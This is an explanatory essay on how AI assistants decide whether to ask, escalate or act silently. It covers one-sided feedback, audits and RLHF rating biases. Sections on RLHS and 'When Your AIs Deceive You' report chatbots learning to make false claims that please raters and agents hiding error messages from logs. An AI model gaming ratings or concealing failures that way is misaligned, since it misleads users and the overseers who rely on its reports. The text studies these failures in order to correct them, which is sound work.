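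The working paper estimates that one extra year saves about $20 per household a year, which is probably too high. It assumes that a household used 105 million BTU of electricity (about 30,800 kilowatt-hours), which looks more like a household's use of all forms of energy. At 10,000 kilowatt-hours, the same price difference would save about $7.

The records also did not consistently show whether the company or the commission had asked for a review. Leaver answers that if companies seeking higher prices had caused the result, longer terms should have been associated with higher bills. Experience is a more serious rival explanation, since commissioners with longer terms have more time to learn the job. The immediate drop after terms were cut counts against it, because sitting commissioners keep the experience they already have. Leaver leaves a proper test to later work. The study is strong evidence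 against the idea that companies had bought the commissioners and moderate evidence that the commissioners were avoiding criticism.

For an assistant, the review corresponds to a question or a referral, and doing nothing corresponds to a silent decision. Users who object to needless interruptions correspond to the company. But a language model has no career, and users don't complain strategically, so the career concern fits the people responsible for the model better. A product manager whose work is judged every quarter has a short horizon, like a commissioner near the end of her term. An AI company with a weak model might also prefer it to ask little, since each question shows customers what the model could not work out. This last point is a guess from the theory that the utility data can't confirm.

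### When the argument fails

A higher threshold does harm only when some decisions have risks between the old value and the new one, so the bias matters most for tasks with many such decisions. If nearly all of the shop's refunds are either obvious, with risks below 5%, or close to guesses, with risks above 20%, the assistant will behave almost the same way at both thresholds.

A designer who knows what share of each cost is counted can also correct for it. If the signal contains a quarter of the error cost, weighting every reported error by four brings the threshold back to 5%. Models can apply such a weight when given one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model, on worked examples that compared the expected costs of acting and escalating, with errors costing between 2 and 50 times as much as an escalation. In tests, the model almost always chose the option with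 the lower expected cost, including on a kind of task it had not seen in training. The prompts included the likely accuracy of the model's prediction. When the researchers removed that information, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%.

This shows that a designer can set the threshold deliberately, but the designer may still not know how much worse an error is than a question. If the shop judges how bad errors are from the complaints it receives, it will tell the model that an error is 5 times as bad as a question instead of 20 times, and a well-trained model will apply a threshold of 20%.

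A single weight also fails when the counted share of errors varies between tasks. Suppose an assistant makes charts and housing decisions in equal numbers, with equal costs, and the signal contains every chart error but no housing error. The average counted share is a half, so the designer doubles the weight on errors. The assistant now asks about charts when the risk is only 2.5%, so it asks too often. It still never refers a housing case, because the signal contains no housing errors for the weight to act on. Someone has to set the cost of those errors using information from outside the signal.

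Concern for reputation may eventually give a company reason to count errors that today's ratings leave out, because users who discover old mistakes can leave, warn others or sue. If this raised v_w from a quarter to three quarters, most of the damage in the example would disappear. But it works only for errors that people eventually discover and trace to the assistant. It should work well for a deleted database, tolerably for a wrong tax return, and hardly at all for an applicant who blames the housing shortage instead of the assistant. In Leaver's model, concern for reputation actually causes the bias, because observers see only one kind of mistake.

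The formula gives the threshold at which a system would settle if its makers followed the signal all the way, but the system may start below the right value. Suppose the shop launches an assistant that asks at any risk above 1%, which gives a true cost of 0.98 per decision. As the makers follow the biased signal and raise the threshold towards 5%, both the counted cost and the true cost fall. The true cost exceeds its launch level only once the threshold passes 9%. If the makers stop before then, the bias has done more good than harm. However, the counted cost keeps falling until 20%, so they will see no reason on the dashboard to stop.

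## What can be learned when only escalated decisions are checked?

A designer who correctly weighs interruptions against errors still needs to know how often the system would be wrong. Much of that evidence comes from people's answers when the system escalates. A customer who replies "the £60 one" shows whether the assistant's guess was right. When the assistant pays the refund without asking, it usually gets no information about whether it was right. Feedback that follows only one of the two choices is called one-sided feedback.

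*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) introduced the standard model of this problem. A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a bad apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner finds out whether an apple was good only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter. Users correct the filter when junk reaches their inbox but rarely check the spam folder for real messages.

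For an AI system, escalating a decision is like tasting an apple, because only escalated decisions are checked. Asking an unnecessary question is like tasting a bad apple, and making a silent error is like throwing away a good one.

### How a threshold stays too high

Suppose the shop's assistant knows that the right threshold is 5% and learns the risk of each kind of refund from customers' answers. When a customer has ordered two lamps, its first guess is wrong 8% of the time, so it should always ask. After each answer it estimates the risk as

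(corrections + 1) / (answers + 2),

a standard formula that keeps a short record from giving an estimate of zero. It stops asking about a kind of refund once the estimate falls below 5%.

If the first 19 customers all confirm the guess, the approval rate is 100% and the estimate is 1/21, or 4.8%, so the assistant stops asking. The chance of this is 0.92^19, or about 20%. After that nobody corrects the assistant, so the approval rate and the estimate don't change, even though about one refund in twelve goes to the wrong lamp. The assistant can also stop later, after a longer record that includes a few corrections. The total chance that it stops for good is about 35%.

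The assistant can also ask too often, but that mistake is temporary. If the true risk is 2%, it should not ask, yet a few early corrections may keep it asking for too long. Each question adds to the record, so it is certain to stop eventually, after about 32 questions on average. But if early questions happen to bring too few corrections, the assistant can stop asking permanently when it should continue. The threshold it applies in practice is then too high for some kinds of refund, even though it has both costs right.

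The trap is inescapable only if silent errors never come to light. If one customer in four complained about a wrong refund, 1,000 silent refunds would lead to about 20 complaints, and the shop could tell the assistant to start asking again. The housing association gets no complaints that would alert it to silent errors.

### The price of finding out

Raman and colleagues compare two problems. In the first, only one variety of apple is good, and in the second, only one is bad; the learner does not know which. With full feedback, the learner makes at most one mistake on either problem. With apple-tasting feedback, that is still true of the second problem, because the learner can taste everything until it finds the bad variety, then avoid it. In the first problem, a learner that discards everything may go on discarding the good variety forever. A system that is usually right but has one blind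 spot faces the first, harder problem.

The learner can protect itself by tasting a random fraction p of the apples it believes to be bad. Over T apples, this wastes at most about pT tastes, and the learner will discard the good variety about 1/p times before tasting it. The total number of mistakes, pT + 1/p, is smallest when p = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. For 10,000 apples, the best rate is one in a hundred, which leads to up to about 200 mistakes, compared with one under full feedback. If missing a good apple is 20 times as bad as wasting a taste, the best rate rises to about 4.5%.

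This agrees with a general bound from Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (2000), in *Apple Tasting*, which Raman and colleagues restate. If a learner with full feedback would make at most M₊ needless tastes and M₋ wrongful discards, a randomised version can keep its expected mistakes under one-sided feedback to

M₊ + 2√(T × M₋).

Only wrongful discards cause greater losses as T grows. Raman and colleagues also prove that no method can avoid growth of order √T in the problem with one good variety.

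Every successful method has to taste some apples that look bad, but it doesn't have to choose them at random. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, show that a learner can manage without randomness, though their guarantee allows somewhat more mistakes. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), in *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, let the learner choose the order of the cases, as a company does when it decides which applicants to interview. This helps with some problems, but by their classification the learner still makes roughly √T mistakes on the problem with one good variety.

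*Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) presents the model closest to escalation. In its example, a small device, such as a smart speaker, can classify a request itself or send it to an accurate but expensive model in the cloud. The device learns the right answer only when it sends the request on. Unlike the apple taster, it may need to keep escalating hard cases forever. The analysis counts its mistakes separately from its unnecessary escalations.

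Their method starts with a list of candidate rules, each of which decides some requests and escalates the rest. Whenever the device escalates and learns the correct answer, it deletes every rule that would have answered wrongly. If a remaining rule would decide the next request, the device follows that rule, except that with probability p it escalates anyway. Each time the rule it is following would answer wrongly, there is therefore a probability p that the rule is deleted, and the chance that a faulty rule is still on the list after k errors is about (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, the chance after 300 errors is 5%.

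A higher p exposes faulty rules sooner but adds unnecessary escalations. Gangrade and colleagues show that, ignoring constants and the number of rules, a method that makes about T^μ mistakes over T requests must also make about T^(1−μ) extra escalations in the worst case. For 10,000 requests, that could mean 100 mistakes and 100 extra escalations, or 10 mistakes and 1,000 extra escalations.

They also point out that the feedback can be reversed. In earlier work by Cortes and colleagues, the system learns the truth only when it does *not* abstain. The same is true of an assistant that hands a customer over to staff and never learns the outcome. One-sided feedback favours not escalating only when the answers to escalated cases reach whoever sets the threshold.

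### What an approval rate can show

Approval rates come from one-sided feedback, since they cover only the actions the system asked about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Neither post explains how Anthropic measured the rate, so the difference may not reflect a trend. Anthropic also published both figures to support a change that reduced the number of prompts.

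Prompts can be justified even when users approve 93% of them. If the 7% refusal rate is the true risk that each action is wrong, and a prompt does 1 unit of harm while a wrong action does 20, then each prompt prevents 1.4 units of expected harm. Every prompt is therefore justified, including the 93 in 100 that end in approval. Under these assumptions, the agent should ask whenever the risk exceeds 5%, so a perfectly calibrated agent could have an approval rate of up to 95%.

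At 97% approval, the same calculation gives the opposite result. A 3% risk amounts to 0.6 units of expected harm, less than the harm of a prompt, so the prompts would be over-escalation if they were all alike. That conclusion depends on how harmful an error is. If a wrong command were 100 times as bad as a prompt, the threshold would be 1% and the prompts would again be worthwhile.

The actions that trigger prompts also probably differ in risk. Suppose nine in ten carry a 1% risk and the tenth carries 21%, so the average is still 3%. If asking costs 1 unit and an error costs 20, asking about 100 actions costs 100 units, never asking costs 60, and asking only about the ten risky ones costs 28. A designer who went by the average would remove all the prompts, even though keeping only the ten risky ones would cost less than half as much. To set a threshold, a designer needs to know the refusal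 rate among cases close to it.

Many actions are missing from the rate because they run without a prompt, so no one approves or refuses them. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

Even when prompts appear, users who approve them out of habit miss errors. Anthropic had a research vendor replace one prompt in each session of a coding study with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the 1,053 paid testers (13.6%) refused it. If users refused only 13.6% of the actions they should refuse, a refusal rate of 3% would imply a true error rate of 22%. That estimate is probably far too high, since the testers were not working on their own projects and ordinary refusals may have nothing to do with danger. Still, the refusal rate is not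 an upper limit on risk when people approve without reading.

Inattention does not simply strengthen the case for prompts, though. If a reviewer catches only a share f of the errors and spoils no correct actions, a prompt is worthwhile only when

r > c_e / (f × c_w).

With f at 13.6% and costs of 1 and 20, the threshold rises from 5% to 37%. The errors are more common than the approvals suggest, but the prompts also prevent fewer of them. Users may give more attention to a different form of escalation. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some users may just have wanted a different approach, so this figure is not an error rate either.

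### Asking when the answer seems obvious

Brantley, Sharaf and Daumé (2020), in *Active Imitation Learning with Noisy Guidance*, tested whether random extra questions help in practice. Their program learned to label words in three tasks: finding names in English text, finding key phrases in scientific text, and identifying parts of speech in modern Greek. It could get labels from a source that was easy to consult but unreliable, such as a dictionary, and from an expert whose time it was meant to save.

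When the program was unsure of a word, a second component predicted whether the expert would disagree with the cheap label. If it predicted disagreement, the program asked the expert. Otherwise, the program accepted the cheap label and trained on it. When the component wrongly predicted agreement, nobody noticed, and the error went into the training data.

To counter this, the researchers adapted a rule from Helmbold and colleagues. When the component predicts agreement, the program asks the expert anyway with probability

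√((m + 1) / t),

where t is the number of cases checked so far and m is the number of mistakes among them. After 100 checks without a mistake, the probability is 10%. After 10,000 it is 1%, or 5% if those checks revealed 24 mistakes. The program asks less as a clean record grows, but it never stops altogether. The researchers raised the rate further for the most common labels, where a rare disagreement is easy to miss.

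Without the random questions, the program learned faster but ended with substantially lower scores on names and key phrases. The questions made little difference on the Greek task. This is direct evidence that one-sided feedback can leave a system stuck at worse performance, although the expert was simulated and each result averages only three runs. Even with the random questions, the program's scores on names never quite matched those of a version that consulted the expert whenever it was unsure. Brantley and colleagues suspect that the second component became overconfident too quickly.

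A system must also learn how reliable its reviewer is, and it sees the reviewer's work only on cases it escalates. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists' specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning.

Such a drop should raise the threshold. If a reviewer errs 3% of the time when fresh and 15% when tired, then with costs of 1 and 20, the threshold should rise from 8% to 20%. Once she has rested, it should return to 8%. But the system is still sending her only cases with a risk above 20%, and if those are rare, it gets little evidence that she has recovered.

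Mou and colleagues simulated reviewers whose accuracy changed over a series of 50 images in the same way as that of three real annotators. A system that allowed for these changes was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored them. Withholding all feedback about the reviewer lowered the system's accuracy by at most 0.36 points, because the system had already learned the usual pattern in training. Feedback mattered more when the reviewer departed from that pattern. It raised the system's accuracy by 0.58 points when one simulated reviewer's accuracy temporarily fell by an extra 15 points.

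These effects are small, and the experiment covers only half of the problem, because the system learned to classify images from a fully labelled training set and so had no blind spots like the lamp assistant's. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that a system which rarely defers cannot detect a reviewer's recovery. They suggest occasional extra deferrals but do not test them.

### Auditing silent decisions

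Extra escalations interrupt people. An audit of randomly chosen silent decisions can provide much of the same evidence without delaying the user. The audit comes too late to prevent an error, but the shop may still be able to correct the refund.

If a share x of silent decisions are wrong, the chance that n random checks find no error is (1 − x)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

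(1 − x)^n = 0.05, so x ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − x is close to −x when x is small. If a sample of 300 contains no errors, the error rate is therefore below 1% with 95% confidence. If a sample of 60 contains none, it is below 5%. One error among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to the group that was sampled. If refunds with two lamps make up 1% of silent decisions, a general sample of 300 will include about three of them. If the assistant gets 8% of these refunds wrong, there is a 78% chance that all three are right. Checking 60 of these refunds would reveal about five errors, enough to suggest that the assistant should start asking again.

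Audits are most useful just below the threshold. In the earlier example, undercounted errors moved the threshold from 5% to 20%, and decisions with risks between those values were wrong 12.5% of the time. Auditors who check sixty decisions in that range should find seven or eight errors. If the threshold were correctly set at 5%, they should find about three in sixty decisions just below it. An audit can reveal a bias that looks like good performance on a dashboard, provided the system's estimates of its own risk are accurate enough to select the right cases.

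Rare errors are much harder to find. If an error does as much harm as 50,000 questions and happens once in 10,000 decisions, its expected harm per decision equals that of five questions, so it would be worth asking every time. A random sample of 300 decisions would miss the error 97% of the time. It would take about 30,000 checks that find no such error to show that the rate is below one in 10,000. Small organisations have the same difficulty with more common errors. For example, a housing association that closes 400 files a year and audits 1% of them checks only four.

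Some errors are also too harmful to learn from afterwards. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies irreparable mistakes and proves that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking a mentor for help or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm can learn under ordinary conditions, both how often the algorithm asks and how far it falls short of the mentor can approach zero over time.

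*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) describes a method in which an agent acts alone in situations similar to those its mentor has already handled, and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, because an outcome shows whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. For the same reason, an audit that checks only outcomes will pass a reckless decision that happened to turn out well.

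An audit that comes too early misses delayed harm. A week after the assistant classed the freelancer's laptop as fully deductible, an auditor would see the same receipt the assistant saw and might well agree. The auditor could wait for the tax office's letter, but by then the results would apply to a model the company has already replaced.

When an error affects a third party, the evidence may be outside the records. An auditor who opens the housing applicant's file will find a vague doctor's letter and a plausible reason for the lower priority band. If auditors recognise only half of the errors they see, finding none in n files supports an upper limit of 6/n on the error rate, so 300 checks put the rate below 2% instead of 1%. If the file contains no sign of the error, checking more files won't help, and the auditor has to call the applicant or her doctor.

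## Does training on people's ratings teach models not to ask?

Customers' answers and audits can correct a system already in use, but by then training has shaped how readily its model asks questions. Part of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model towards the replies people prefer. If people judge a question before seeing what it leads to, RLHF could teach the model to guess instead of asking.

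### How a preference label is made

To make a preference label, a rater reads a conversation and two possible next replies, then picks the better one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, participants saw the replies side by side and rated them on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Such labels are noisy. When ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, they preferred the same reply in only 68% of 75 comparisons.

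Suppose the rater reads the message about the broken lamp. Reply A says that a refund for the £15 lamp is on its way, and reply B asks which lamp broke. The rater didn't place the order, so they can't tell from the screen that A is wrong. They can see that B hasn't solved the problem yet, but they don't see the next turn, when the customer's answer would make the question useful. The rating therefore reflects the full inconvenience of the question but only those errors that the rater happens to think of.

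Rater instructions may add to the effect. The guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public collection of such labels, tell raters to penalise answers that are too short and leave out important information. A clarifying question is short and contains none of the answer, so a rater who applied this rule literally would mark it down.

Training can also turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit. RLHF usually converts the labels into a numerical reward R, chosen so that the odds of a rater preferring reply A to reply B are e^(R_A − R_B). If 60% of raters prefer the guess, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the guess earns 0.41 more reward than the question. Training then maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, with weight k, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, the model's original odds of guessing are multiplied by

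e^((R_A − R_B)/k) = 1.5^(1/k).

Suppose the original model guesses and asks equally often. If k is 1, it will still ask 40% of the time after training. If k is 0.1, the odds of guessing rise to 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, and it will ask less than 2% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this optimum exactly, and the reward varies between requests, but a model could still almost stop asking even though four in ten raters preferred the question.

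### Labels that look one turn ahead

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this kind of labelling is why language models so often assume one reading of an ambiguous request. They test a remedy rather than this explanation, letting the conversation continue for one more exchange before anyone judges it.

Their method simulates several users who send the same request but want different answers. If the model asks a clarifying question, each user replies and then gets an answer. Whether the model asks or answers directly, the response's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.

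Suppose five people ask who won the football, and three mean soccer while two mean the American game. A direct answer about soccer satisfies three of the five, so it would win a vote among them. If the model asks first and then answers everyone correctly, it satisfies all five, so the question is labelled as the better response. If it would satisfy three or fewer even after asking, the direct answer is labelled as better, with ties decided this way to discourage needless questions.

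Zhang and colleagues tested the method with three small open models on 1,960 factual questions that people had typed into Google, 1,172 of them ambiguous. They measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of expected answers a model gives with the share of its answers that are right. The three models scored 32.8, 36.5 and 33.9 when trained on the new labels and 28.3, 30.9 and 29.5 when trained on standard labels, an average gain of about 5 points. The standard labels came from an existing reward model built on 3.8 million judgements of single replies.

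But every model in this comparison always asked a question, and the labels only affected which question it asked. The gain is evidence that single replies are a poor basis for judging whether a question is useful, but not that standard labels make models ask less.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing this, because the models could choose between asking and answering. Before preference training, the three models asked about 12%, 40% and 43% of the time. After training on the new labels, they asked 56%, 57% and 61% of the time, and F1 rose by between 1 and 4 points. Changing what the labels are based on can therefore change how often a model asks. However, the experiment did not include matching models that had the same choice but were trained on standard labels, so it cannot show what effect standard labels would have had.

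The extra questions also matched people's judgements of ambiguity poorly. The Llama 2-based model's decisions to ask or answer agreed with those judgements 53.7% of the time, barely more than the 52.1% achieved by choosing at random while asking equally often. The model was better at recognising when its own direct answer would be enough, with 61.9% accuracy compared with 55.4% for random choices.

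The simulated users may have made asking look more useful than it is. They knew the expected answer. The researchers discarded any reply that contained it, but a reply could still give a hint. This might help explain why asking improved F1 even on questions with only one interpretation, though Zhang and colleagues suggest that clarification helps a model recall the right answer.

### Ratings given before the outcome

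Raters who see one extra turn can judge whether a question helped, but not whether a purchase turned out well. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied hindsight feedback, which is a rating given after the consequences of an answer are known or simulated. They trained chatbots to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each simulated customer had a requirement and chose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see every option's features, but the customer had to ask about them.

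For each of the three tasks, the researchers collected 10,000 preference pairs for training and 1,000 for validation. A larger language model played the customer and judged which of two conversations was better. Under immediate feedback, it judged at the end of the conversation. Under hindsight feedback, it was first told whether the chosen option met the requirement.

They then compared the customer's satisfaction with a measure of true utility:

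- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the purchase fails the requirement
- otherwise, the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid

Suppose the customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the two that have it cost $1,438 and $1,860. The cheaper one gives a utility of 1, the more expensive one 0.77, and a television without 8K gives −1.

Training on immediate feedback raised satisfaction but lowered utility. In the shopping task, a Llama 2 model trained this way reached an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while utility fell to −0.71, which means its customers would have done better to buy nothing. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility rose to 0.18. The restaurant and course tasks showed the same pattern with a different model.

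Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a customer who rates a conversation before using the product is rating her expectations, which the chatbot can raise by making false claims. Once she knows the outcome, a false claim no longer raises her rating. The simulated outcomes need not be very accurate for this to work. When the small chatbot model simulated them itself, utility was still positive, at 0.12.

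The researchers also ran a study in which 200 people shopped with the help of one of two chatbots. Each person rated the conversation, learned whether any purchase met the requirement, rated the conversation again, and could return the item.

| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
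| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company looking only at the first row would have no reason to prefer the better chatbot. This is strong evidence that satisfaction at the end of a conversation can hide bad advice, at least when customers can't check it. The evidence that training on real people's ratings would have produced the same behaviour is weaker, because a language model supplied the training labels. In a separate check, the model's preferences matched those of the majority of human participants in all ten scenarios tested, but that result is still compatible with disagreement in up to 26% of scenarios.

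The study tests whether chatbots give misleading advice, not whether they escalate. The chatbot already had the product information, so it didn't need to ask the customer for a missing fact or pass her to a member of staff. The cases closest to escalation are those where the product information was incomplete. In one, the listing for a $953 television didn't specify whether it could play 3D films. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that it could, while the one trained on hindsight said that this information was missing and recommended a suitable model at $1,475. A system has to recognise such gaps before it can escalate them, but here the chatbot only admitted the gap and did not ask for help.

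Hindsight feedback can also miss errors. In another case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The hindsight-trained chatbot offered only a $950 model, although a $770 one also had them. The simulated customer learned that her racks were adjustable but not that she had overpaid. This problem resembles one-sided feedback.

The simulation also has to run long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that, under a standard model of how people choose, hindsight judgements approach the ideal ones as the simulated period grows. A simulation that ended after a week would miss the tax office's letter about the laptop. In the housing case, no period would be long enough if only the caseworker gave a rating.

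### Raters who see only part of the work

Agents create a further difficulty because much of their work is hidden from the rater. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this mathematically. In its example, an agent installs software and the rater sees only a log of the output. The agent can add an instruction that keeps error messages out of the log. If the rater takes a log without errors as a good sign, training will favour hiding them.

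Their main theorem shows that hiding failures is only one of two possible results. Let J be the average true value of a way of behaving, and let J_obs be its average value as it appears to the rater. The difference between them is

J_obs − J = average overestimate − average underestimate.

Training on the rater's choices maximises J_obs, which measures how good the model's behaviour looks to the rater. Suppose the resulting behaviour looks better than the best behaviour but is actually worse. Compared with the best behaviour, J_obs is higher and J, the behaviour's actual quality, is lower, so J_obs minus J is larger. The rater therefore either overestimates the model more, which Lang and colleagues call "deceptive inflation", or underestimates it less, which they call "overjustification".

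In overjustification, the model makes its good conduct visible in a way that makes its work less useful overall. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting going through last week's work. The adviser learns more about that work, but they have no time left to plan the next steps. In the software example, a sceptical rater may assume that a silent log means the agent skipped a step, so the agent learns to produce long logs, even though people don't want to read them.

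Lang and colleagues do not discuss clarifying questions, but the same reasoning could apply to them. Suppose, as before, that the assistant should ask about a refund when the risk is above 5%, but the rater cannot tell how risky each refund was. She will prefer a question whenever she *believes* the risk is above 5%. If she believes the risk is 2% when it is actually 10%, the assistant will learn from her labels to stay silent when it should ask. If she makes the reverse mistake, it will learn to ask needlessly.

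A partial view can therefore bias raters in either direction, depending on whether they trust the system too much or too little. Too much trust seems more likely when the system writes fluently and the subject is unfamiliar, as it was for the customers in Liang and colleagues' study. A rater who has just read about an agent deleting a database might trust the system too little.

In principle, a designer could correct for what raters cannot see. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations based on the software example. Standard training never produced the best behaviour. Training that accounted for the rater's limited view produced it in three of the simulations, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. The correction requires an accurate description of the rater's beliefs, which is easy to specify in a simulation but much harder to get from people.

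### Rewards for whole conversations

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extend the look-ahead to several turns. To score a reply, they have a simulated user continue the conversation, then score the resulting conversation for task success, brevity and interactivity. The reply's reward is the average score over such continuations.

In one of their examples, a user wants a function that splits a text file into words. Reply A supplies code that also removes common words, which the user did not want. Reply B first asks about the user's preferences. A language model that judged each reply's helpfulness without considering later turns preferred A. A score for task success alone gave both replies zero, since A was wrong and B had not answered yet. B scored much higher than A when the score was based on later turns. This is the pattern Zhang and colleagues suspected, although it is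 a single example and the judge was not a person.

Training on these rewards made the model ask more often, including when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how common ambiguity is and how much worse an error is than a question. If 100 of 1,000 requests are ambiguous, the training adds about 37 useful questions and 163 needless ones. If a guess at an ambiguous request is wrong half the time and a question always prevents the error, those 200 extra questions prevent about 18.5 errors on average. If an error is 20 times as bad as a question, preventing that many is worth asking about 370 questions, so the training helps. If an error is only five times as bad, it is worth asking only about 90, and the training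 makes the model worse overall.

Part of the increase may come from the interactivity score, which could reward questions whether or not they help. The same mixture of scores worked less well when the researchers left out the simulated future turns, so looking ahead does seem to improve results.

In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an assistant, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%. People can evidently value an assistant that asks questions if they experience the benefit before rating it. But the trained model also helped them write better documents, so the questions may not be the only reason for the higher satisfaction. People took longer with a third assistant, which had only been told to ask questions, than with the original model, and one participant complained that it kept repeating the same questions.

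Scoring whole conversations can also teach a model to ask less. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trains a model with an explicit penalty for each kind of reply. Before training, the model overused clarifying questions on one set of ambiguous queries. Afterwards, it answered directly more often and asked more of its questions in response to the ambiguous queries. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) uses a similar score to evaluate existing models. One, K2-Think V2, usually worked out what the user wanted but took so many turns that its overall score was strongly negative.

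Even when the reward accounts for both interruptions and errors, a model may not learn to ask enough. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) compares training methods on tasks that need up to three questions. In the tasks that needed all three, a model trained with ArCHer, a reinforcement learning method, stopped asking at the right point 34% of the time, compared with 67% for a model trained on worked examples. Most of the ArCHer model's mistakes were answers given one question too early. In one training run with another method, GRPO, the model stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 practice conversations.

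These failures can't come from raters who overlooked wrong answers, because accuracy was part of the reward. Perhaps reinforcement learning has trouble connecting an early question with a success several turns later. Rewarding the model for asking helps only up to a point. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a moderate bonus for clarifying ambiguous queries worked best, and a larger one made the model catch fewer of them.

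### How people rate an assistant that asks first

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) measured how 180 people responded to an assistant's questions in everyday tasks, such as choosing a smart lock and arranging its installation. The assistant asked half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering, and answered the rest straight away. Each person received three answers, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing installation in two weeks when the deadline was one week.

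People were more satisfied with the assistant that asked, rating it 5.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9. Only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that doing so took extra effort. This counts against the assumption that a question always annoys the user, though the conditions were favourable because the researchers had picked the best of three candidate questions for each part of a task, and the answers followed the preferences people gave.

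The questions also made people less likely to catch errors. Those who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing each of the assistant's answers, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% in the other group. They also accepted errors more often in parts of the task the assistant had asked about. Someone who has just said she wants to install the lock herself may feel that installation is settled and overlook the delivery date.

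A company that trained on ratings like these might therefore get a model that asks more, though partly because questions make users feel understood. Rating the whole conversation removes a bias against questions, because by the end the user has seen the benefit of a question, but the user may still not have seen a silent error. The "immediate" ratings in Liang and colleagues' study also came at the end of a conversation, and they still rewarded false claims.

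### The missing comparison

Zheng and colleagues collected ratings only after the whole exchange, so their results do not show whether a rater would choose a question or a guess when shown both side by side. The other studies do not show that human labels of single replies reduce how often a model asks. Testing this would require training two copies of the same model on the same set of replies, each pairing a question with a guess. Raters would label the pairs for one copy after seeing only the replies, and for the other after seeing how each conversation ended. If the first copy asked less at the same true risk of error, the difference in labels would be the cause.

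Without that comparison, we can only infer that ordinary preference labels teach models not to ask. The inference is plausible because experiments show that the choice of reward can change how often models ask, and that early ratings can reward confident mistakes. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) also finds that current models often recognise ambiguity but typically answer anyway more than 95% of the time, which fits the inference. But developers may also want this behaviour, as OpenAI does when it tells its models to attempt the task in most cases.

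The inference is weaker still for hand-offs and referrals, because the experiments trained models only to ask the user questions. A rater who sees one reply would probably find a referral to a housing panel even less helpful than a question, since the panel would take weeks to answer. But she might recognise that the decision is serious and approve of the caution.

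## Do current models escalate too little?

If training on early ratings discourages questions, we would expect deployed models to ask less often than the risks justify. Researchers have counted models' questions in logged conversations, in benchmarks with missing information and in one commercial product. A low count alone is weak evidence that a model asks too little, because a model that guesses correctly doesn't need to ask, so the more useful studies also record whether a question was needed.

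### How rarely older chatbots asked

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar et al., 2025) studied logs of people talking to OpenAI's models, taken from the public WildChat collection and Microsoft's Bing Chat. Users clarified something or asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, while the assistants did so in 2% of theirs.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because users and assistants have different jobs. In a third collection, people playing the assistant also clarified in only 2% of turns. The corrections are stronger evidence. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a language model, but in 3% when a person played the assistant. The models also gave more than the user had asked for in 45% of turns, compared with 5% for the human assistants. An assistant can cover several readings of a request instead of asking which one is right,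 but the user then has to find the relevant part.

Shaikh and colleagues also built a test from WildChat requests. Models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet responded correctly to 96% of the requests that needed no question, but asked a suitable question for only 2% of those that did. A model that almost never asks would get the same result. The researchers chose the requests by how users had reacted to older OpenAI models, so a better first answer might have made some of the questions unnecessary. The models were at least able to ask. When the researchers added an instruction to ask on requests likely to go wrong, a small Llama model scored 54% overall, twice the score of the best model without the instruction.

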